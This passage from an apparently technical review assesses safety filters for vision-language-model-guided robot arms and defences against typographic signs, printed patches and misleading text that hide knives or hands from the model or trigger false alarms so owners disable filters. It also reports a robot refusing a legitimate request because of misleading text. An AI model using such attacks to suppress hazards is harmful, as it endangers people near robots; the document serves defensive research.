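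Geometry also cannot show that the robot must not carry water over a laptop, because the space there is free. The filter could ban the robot from carrying anything over any object, but then the robot could not lift a cup over a sponge. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* lists other failures that a fixed distance does not capture well, including making a stack unstable, grasping an object from an unsafe side and putting something heavy on a fragile surface.

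A designer can use geometry to set a basic margin around everything and a VLM to add further rules, much as Brunke and colleagues keep separate collision constraints. If the VLM overlooks a hand, the robot still keeps the basic margin around it, but not the wider one the VLM would have added.

A stricter version would start every object with the wide margin and reduce it only when the VLM identifies the object as harmless. Leaving the hand off the list would then have no effect. The attacker would have to make the VLM misidentify it as something harmless. A printed label might do this for a container but is less likely to work for a hand. This version would not solve the laptop problem, since the robot would still need to know which loads to keep away from which objects.

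### Can a larger margin cover a missing object?

Some filters keep a list of known hazards but allow for errors in the robot's measurements. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider a robot that estimates its state from sensor data such as images. They assume a known limit ε on the error in this estimate. Their filter replaces the ordinary CBF condition with

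dh/dt − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

where the software computes h and dh/dt from the estimated state. The terms a and b grow in proportion to ε, so a less accurate estimate leads to tighter limits on the robot.

In the earlier example of a gripper approaching a knife, h = d − 0.10 and α(h) = 10h. The formulas of Dean and colleagues then give a = 10ε and b = 0, so the speed limit becomes

v ≤ 10(d_est − 0.10 − ε)

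where d_est is the estimated distance in metres. Without the correction, an estimate that was 6 centimetres too high let the gripper come within 4 centimetres of the knife. With ε = 0.06, the filter subtracts that error and the gripper stays 10 centimetres away. The price is that it stops 16 centimetres away when the estimate is correct.

If the VLM leaves out the knife, the filter has no estimated distance and no inequality to tighten. If the software instead reported a default distance, such as 2 metres, whenever it didn't detect a knife, ε would have to be nearly 2 metres to protect a knife directly in front of the gripper, and the robot could hardly move. Dean and colleagues also assume that each measurement corresponds to only one state. A hand completely hidden behind a box violates this assumption, because the image would be the same without the hand.

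*ATOM-CBF* adjusts ε to the perception model's uncertainty. The software multiplies an uncertainty score for the current measurement by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in its calibration data, after removing outliers. One version scores uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. Another, based on the SCOD method, uses one network and measures how far the new input is from that network's training data.

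Both versions were tested on a simulated car whose network had learned from small, round obstacles and now faced large squares, triangles and stars. With an ordinary CBF filter, the car crashed in 18.0% of 1,000 runs and got stuck in 18.4%. It never crashed with either version of ATOM-CBF, but it got stuck in 66.3% of runs with the version that used several networks, compared with only 3.9% with SCOD. In a separate test with a four-legged robot and fog-like images, the collision rate fell from 97% to zero.

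These results are good evidence that an adaptive margin can compensate for poor estimates of an obstacle's position. But each scene contained one stationary obstacle whose radius the filter knew, and the network always returned a distance and an angle, so it could not omit the obstacle. A VLM that confidently omits a knife might not produce a high uncertainty score. Even if it did, a larger ε would only widen the margins around the objects the VLM listed. Slowing the whole arm when uncertainty is high would be more useful, because it does not require knowing where the missing object is.

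*GUARDIAN* is designed for deliberate attacks, but only those that change each sensor value by at most a known amount. It computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's output and uses them to find a set of states that must include the true one. The filter accepts the nominal action only if it is safe for every state in the set. In a simulation, an attack on the camera images made a taxiing aircraft leave the runway, but with GUARDIAN it stayed on.

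The attack in that test could change each pixel by at most 0.021. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. A printed patch can turn a dark pixel almost white, so the limit would have to be close to 1 within the patch. The set of possible states might then be so large that no useful movement is safe in all of them. The filter also knew in advance where the runway's edges were, and a robot lacks that information about a knife that is missing from its list.

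To protect against an object missing from the detections, the safety filter would need a limit on the chance of a missed detection. CORE's guarantee includes such a limit but does not account for an attacker.

### When the policy and the filter share an encoder

Some filters use a neural network to predict from the camera image whether an action is safe, without first listing the hazards. An encoder compresses the image into a set of numbers called a latent, which the filter takes as input. Reusing the policy's encoder saves computation. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same latent for the policy and for the network that rates each action's safety. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* uses π0.5's encoder, although separate controllers proposed the actions in its tests.

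If the policy and the safety filter share an encoder that discards information about a knife, the policy cannot steer around the knife and the filter cannot correct the policy. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) found this kind of information loss without an attacker. In the simulation, a ball moved through a maze to a goal, and the camera images showed a randomly placed block. The planner's encoder had learned to predict how the scene would change, not to judge safety.

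The team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter that used the planner's encoder made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. In 116 pairs it accepted the action both times, including when the ball would hit the block. Adding safety labels to the planner's training helped only a little, while a separate encoder trained on safety labels did much better:

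| Encoder used by the filter | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Runs in which the ball got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's encoder | 15.3% | 0% | 61% |
| Planner's encoder, trained with safety labels | 11.6% | 10% | 68% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.9% | 86% | 22% |

Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions overall, and all three met that target. The first did so despite accepting 15.3% of the actions made dangerous by the block, because most hazards in the maze were walls. The miss rate for one type of hazard, such as blades, can therefore be much higher than the overall rate.

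The results come from one simulated maze. The separate encoder also had a different architecture, so separation may not explain the whole improvement. But Tabbara and colleagues also found that adjusting a general-purpose encoder while training the safety filter substantially improved collision avoidance. Keeping the encoders separate should also make an attack harder, since a patch would have to work on both. The defence would be incomplete, because patches computed for one model sometimes work on another, and no encoder can recover a hazard that is absent from the image.

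### What industrial standards require

Factories can protect people without relying on a model to recognise them. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. In *More safety for humans and machines*, an engineer at the sensor manufacturer SICK explains that Part 1 applies to companies that make robots and Part 2 to those that integrate them into machines and systems. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, includes requirements for protective devices and a risk assessment for contact between operators and moving parts.

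Part 2 does not require a fence around every robot. *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, an article by the equipment supplier Servo Dynamics, names light curtains and safety scanners as alternatives. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety specialist, lists three ways for people and robots to work together under the new edition. In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as someone approaches. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike.

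A safety scanner sweeps a laser beam across an area and triggers a response when something enters a protected zone. It does not need to identify the object, so a misleading sign or a patterned shirt that fools a VLM should not affect it in the same way. The zone must be large enough for the robot to stop in time. If a hand approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm moves towards it at 0.2 m/s, and the system needs 0.3 seconds to react and stop, the two can close a gap of up to 54 centimetres. That distance is practical around a factory cell but not when a person and a robot are preparing food at the same table.

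These requirements also don't cover the settings where a VLM-based filter may be most useful. Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes service robots and consumer products for household use, and Part 2 excludes places open to the public or to adults who are not working there (ISO, 2025). Other product-safety rules may apply to a home robot, but its manufacturer cannot assume that meeting ISO 10218 is enough.

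Blades and fragile goods are a separate gap. The standard is mainly about protecting people, and BSI lists clauses that cover the risks of sharp edges. A company can deal with those risks when it designs a fixed production line, because it knows which tools will be there. But equipment that detects people isn't designed to detect a knife left on the table or to protect a vase. Force limits also protect people less when the gripper holds a knife, because a light touch can still cut.

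### The cost of caution

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA had collisions in 8.8% of episodes, compared with 27.0% for AEGIS using true labels, but it failed without a collision in 39.1%, compared with 18.6% for AEGIS. Per 100 episodes, that is 18.2 fewer with a collision and 20.5 more that failed harmlessly. By this rough measure, VLPSA is the better choice if a collision is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a blocked task, as it clearly is when a blade is near a hand.

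Whether VLPSA is worth using depends on the task. In the Object group, VLPSA completed 39.0% of tasks, compared with 68.2% for AEGIS and 49.5% with no filter. A collision would have to be about 1.8 times as bad as a blocked task to justify using VLPSA there. In the Goal group, VLPSA completed far fewer tasks and had slightly more collisions, so it had no measured benefit. AEGIS had perfect knowledge of the obstacle in these results, and an attack that hid the obstacle from its VLM would strengthen the case for VLPSA.

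Some stops are avoidable. Wilkinson and colleagues observed failures in which the policy kept trying to grasp an object that the filter blocked it from touching, and others in which the arm needed to plan a longer route. A policy that took the constraints into account might avoid both. Calibration can also cause unnecessary stops. In the ATOM-CBF experiments, the share of runs in which the car got stuck rose from 3.9% to 71.7% when more outliers were kept in the calibration data for the SCOD version. The extra caution had no measured safety benefit, since there were no collisions at either setting.

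Too many stops could also make a robot less safe if its owner switches off the filter. An attacker could cause such stops by crowding the table with objects or making the perception model uncertain.

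## Can the vision model be hardened or the manipulation detected?

Even filters that avoid every object need VLMs for some of their rules. Designers can try to make these models less sensitive to misleading words and patches, or check the models' answers against other evidence. Most of these defences come from research on image recognition, and none of the experiments described here measured how many hazards stay on a robot's list.

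### Sorting useful signs from misleading ones

The simplest defence against misleading text is to remove all text before the model uses the image, but this also removes helpful text. Chang and colleagues tested seven models with helpful and misleading signs. In an image-editing task, GPT-4o followed plain misleading text in 7.8% of cases and helpful notices in 55.9%. A filter that treated all embedded text as an attack reduced both figures to zero.

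Their own defence calls the same model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's instruction and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan, following the text instead of the instruction if the text was classified as helpful and ignoring the text if it was classified as misleading.

| Model | Followed misleading text, no defence | Followed misleading text, with defence | Followed helpful text, no defence | Followed helpful text, with defence |
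|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

The larger gain is in helpful text. Leaving out either of the two extra calls made the results worse. When the software listed the text but did not classify it, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, far more than with no defence. When the software classified the text without listing it first, Gemini and Claude followed almost no helpful notices.

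These tests used still images with text added digitally, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The defence did much worse against faint noise that the researchers computed with full access to the Qwen model. The noise produced the attacker's plan in 85% to 94% of cases with no defence and in 34% to 56% with this one. An attacker would have to alter the camera's data to use such noise, so this weakness matters less if the attacker can only put up a sign in a kitchen.

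Chang and colleagues scored plans, not lists of hazards, which could matter because a reassuring note beside a knife doesn't conflict with an instruction to fetch a cup. A check that looks mainly for conflicts with the instruction might miss the note. In a more encouraging demonstration, a drone's model chose a rooftop with people on it because of a reassuring sign, but with the defence it rejected the sign because people were visible on the roof. This is a single example of the overriding that Burbano and colleagues measured, so it doesn't show how often the defence works.

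Constraint extraction allows a simpler rule, under which text can add hazards or widen margins but never remove or shrink them. The software could run the hazard query twice, once on the original image and once with the text masked, and keep every hazard from either answer. A wet-floor sign would still count, but a reassuring note couldn't remove a hazard found in the masked image. The mask might cover a hazard that has text printed on it, and an attacker could still add false warnings. None of the studies cited here tested this rule.

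It would also be faster than three calls in a row. If each call took 4.4 seconds, as with CORE's VLM, the defence of Chang and colleagues would need about 13 seconds, and a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel more than 6 metres in that time. An arm that lists its hazards once, before it moves, could tolerate that delay.

### Making CLIP less sensitive to words

Two defences target CLIP, the model that Brunke and colleagues use to name objects. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found that a small number of attention heads in the second half of CLIP's image encoder carry information about written words into the summary token, from which CLIP computes the image's embedding. To find these heads, they added text at a known position to 10,000 photographs and scored each head:

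score = Σ (attention on the text) / (attention on the whole image)

Each attention head's score is a sum over the photographs. The method then switches heads off one at a time, starting with the highest score. It keeps a head off if this improves accuracy on images with misleading text, and stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. This needs no retraining and switches off at most about a tenth of the heads.

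On three sets of real photographs with misleading text, accuracy rose by 9.4 to 31.1 points across five sizes of CLIP. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed within a point of the original, and the largest drop was 1.74 points. But on the largest set of photographs, the defended models still misnamed 27% to 38% of the objects.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, train a single made-up word that the software puts before every category name, so that "knife" becomes "[prefix] knife". The image encoder stays unchanged. They train the prefix both to give correct answers on images with misleading text and to keep answers on ordinary images the same. In their tests, accuracy on real photographs with misleading text rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. Without the second training goal, accuracy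 on ordinary images fell to 55.4%.

Hufe and colleagues compared the two methods on the same CLIP model:

| Photographs with misleading text | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set, 1,000 images | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Second set, under 200 images | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| Third set, 110 images | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |

Neither Dyslexify nor Defense-Prefix is clearly better. Defense-Prefix has a large lead on the second set, and Dyslexify's lead on the third is only about five photographs.

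Azuma and Matsui also tested their prefix in RegionCLIP, a detector built on CLIP, with misleading text inside every object's box. When the detector was given the correct boxes, its average precision was 65.5 on ordinary images, 25.0 with the text, and 41.0 with the text and the prefix. When it had to propose its own boxes, its average precision was 29.6 on ordinary images, and the prefix raised it only from 11.0 to 14.4 on images with the text. The second result is more relevant to robots, which don't start with correct boxes.

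The closest test to hiding a hazard from a robot comes from medicine. Hufe and colleagues added text to images of skin lesions, because such text can make a CLIP-based model classify a malignant lesion as benign. The text lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and the Dyslexify defense raised it by up to 19.3. These figures cover all errors, so they don't show how many malignant lesions were classified as benign.

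Dyslexify may help chat-style VLMs less because it keeps written text from influencing only the summary token. Many VLMs also use the tokens for individual parts of the image, which still contain information about the text. Hufe and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, arguing that written words can't be optimised with gradients. But Burbano and colleagues found effective signs without gradients, by repeatedly querying the target model, and a similar search might find words that work despite Dyslexify.

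### An alarm for objects without a box

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) pairs an ordinary detector with a second network that maps where objects are, but not what they are. The software removes the areas covered by the detector's boxes from this map. If a large enough cluster remains, it raises an alarm, because the cluster suggests an object that the detector has not reported. If the detector draws a box where the second network finds nothing, the software trusts the box.

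This asymmetry is useful against hazard suppression because the alarm responds to missed detections, the error an attacker wants to cause. The second network can miss objects in ordinary scenes without making the detector worse. An attacker who wants to hide a person has to fool both the detector and the second network.

The second network is hard to fool with a small patch because each of its features depends on a region of only 33 × 33 pixels. The features are 8 pixels apart, so a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

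⌈(p + 33 − 1) / 8⌉

features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch this is 8, which means that the patch can corrupt 64 of the map's 2,304 features, or less than 3%. The software also sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch can erase the evidence in the features it reaches but cannot cancel evidence elsewhere.

To use this alarm, AEGIS would need the detector to draw boxes around every object on the table. It prompts Grounding DINO for only one object, so all the others would trigger the alarm. The alarm also doesn't check labels, so a knife with a correct box and the label "ruler" would not trigger it.

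*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) tries to recover the missing box instead of raising an alarm. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, producing 120 partly blank images. Unless a patch is very large, some of these images blank it out completely while leaving many objects visible. The software runs an ordinary detector on all of them and merges the duplicate boxes.

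A recovered box is more useful to a safety filter than an alarm, because the software can build a keep-out region from it. Recovering it takes more than a hundred detector runs per image. Xiang and colleagues report a speed of 25 images per second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, but a system that locates hazards once per episode could run far more slowly.

### What a proof against patches covers

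Both defences come with a proof that holds for any pattern an attacker could print, even one designed with full knowledge of the defence. The proof covers one patch of a stated size on or near an object that remains visible, and it applies only to objects that pass a mathematical check. Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences using a square patch that covers 1% of the image, the same underlying detector and two standard image collections, VOC and COCO:

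| Images and position of the patch | Objects found with no attack | Guaranteed by DetectorGuard | Guaranteed by ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, on the object | 80% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| VOC, far from the object | 80% | 32.7% | 58.9% |
| COCO, on the object | 60% | 3.0% | 15.5% |
| COCO, far from the object | 60% | 13.7% | 41.5% |

With the patch on the object, even ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only about a quarter as many objects as the detector normally finds. Objects outside the guarantee may still be hard to hide, but ObjectSeeker can't prove that a patch won't hide them. With two patches of half the size on the object, the guarantee covered just 5.1% of objects in a test on 200 VOC images.

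The patch in the proof is also small compared with the patterns that hide people. In a 640 × 480 image, a 1% patch covers about 3,070 pixels. The torso in the earlier size estimates covers about 24,300 pixels, so a patterned shirt is far outside the guarantee. The knife blade covers only about 1,900 pixels, so a patch of the permitted size could cover it completely, which would make it impossible to detect.

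In these results, a box counts as a success if it covers any part of the object, however small. So even if the detector is proven to find part of a person, the keep-out region may leave out the person's hand. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover more of the object, the guarantee against patches on the object weakened considerably.

### Training on images with patches

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied it to the vision encoder of OpenVLA. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, v an ordinary image and v′ the same image with a patch, training minimises

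½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the encoder's output for ordinary images unchanged. The second makes the output for a patched image resemble the output for the same image without the patch.

The original OpenVLA failed in every simulated episode under the attack that Xu and colleagues designed. After training, it failed in 39% to 91% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks. The training also lowered the average failure rates under two older attacks that it had not used, by 19.1 and 36.0 percentage points. With no attack, the failure rate was about 1.6 points higher after training.

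Xu and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its task. They did not test hazards, and they report neither collisions nor objects missing from a list. They also trained the policy's encoder, so their result is not evidence about the VLM or the detector that supplies the keep-out regions. The same method might work on Grounding DINO's encoder, but one weakness would matter there. As Xu and colleagues note, a patch may cover an important object during training. The encoder then has to reproduce features of something it can't see, which may damage the encoder.

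### Second views, repeated queries and depth

A robot can also compare its hazard list with a second source, but the benefit depends on how it combines the two. Suppose two cameras each miss a hidden knife 30% of the time, independently. If the software treats anything either camera reports as a hazard, it misses the knife 9% of the time, but if it requires both cameras to report the knife, it misses it 51% of the time. Feng and colleagues' navigation filter, which keeps the regions on which two segmentation methods agree, is closer to the second case. Requiring agreement removes false alarms, but it also lets an attacker succeed by fooling only one of the methods.

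The evidence that a second camera helps is indirect. The patches of Xu and colleagues raised the average failure rate by 74.7 points for OpenVLA, which uses one camera, by 62.0 points for a version with an added wrist camera, and by 31.4 points for π0, which also uses a wrist camera. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view may help, but the models differ in other ways. The experiment gave each camera its own digital patch. A single printed patch would have to work from both angles at once, so a second camera may help more than these figures suggest. No one has tested whether it helps keep a hazard on the list.

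There is even less evidence that repeating the hazard query over time helps. Xiang and Mittal expect that video could make their defence stronger, but leave this to future work. Repetition helps only with misses that vary from one image to the next. Suppose an attack always works in 20% of scenes, and in the rest the VLM misses the hazard 10% of the time. One query misses the hazard 28% of the time, while ten independent queries all miss it about 20% of the time. The robot may have to move the camera to do better. The software should also keep a hazard on the list when a later answer omits it, unless another sensor shows that the object is gone.

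The third check applies DetectorGuard's idea to depth by comparing the list with occupied space in the depth image. The software groups the depth points above the table into objects, removes the target and everything the VLM named, and treats whatever remains as an unnamed hazard. This would expose both a VLM that left out a vase and a detector that failed to find it. A flat printed patch barely changes the depth image. The check works only if the VLM names everything on the table, including harmless objects.

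The studies cited here contain no test of this check under attack. Like the depth camera, it would have difficulty with flat blades and clear glass. A hand that touches a named object may merge with it into one group. The check flags only objects without a name, so a knife that the VLM labels a sponge would pass.

### What the robot should do on an alarm

DetectorGuard stops making predictions when it raises an alarm, which Xiang and Mittal consider useful for a car that can hand control back to its driver. A robot arm in a kitchen may have nobody ready to take over. Stopping is usually safe for a slow arm, but not if it is holding a full cup over a laptop or if someone's hand is moving towards it.

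DetectorGuard's map and the depth image both show where the unexplained object is, so the software could respond to an alarm by putting a wide keep-out region there, slowing the arm and looking again from another angle. If the second look doesn't identify the object, the robot could keep the region in place and ask a person. The robot would need to stop completely only when the software can't locate the problem or the object is too close to avoid.

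DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 0.9% to 4.0% of ordinary images, depending on the detector and the dataset. If images were independent and the rate were 1%, a robot that checked 20 images a second for 15 seconds would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring images are similar, so the real chance would be lower. Checking once a second would reduce the 95% to 14% under the same assumption. The software could also wait for five alarms in a row before responding, but at 20 images a second this takes a quarter of a second, during which an arm moving at 0.2 m/s travels 5 centimetres.

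An attacker could cause false alarms on purpose. DetectorGuard limits how much evidence a patch can erase but not how much it can add, so a patch in an empty spot might look like an unreported object. Misleading text can also cause false alarms. In a demonstration by Chang and colleagues, words in a nearby artwork made an undefended robot arm raise a false safety alert and refuse a legitimate request.

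If every alarm stops the robot, anyone who can leave a printed pattern in the room can keep it from working. An attacker who wants to hide a knife could trigger false alarms for days until the owner switches the alarm off. If the robot responds only around the alarm's location, a false alarm in an empty corner blocks only that corner. A pattern beside the cup the robot has to pick up could still block the task until someone removes the pattern.
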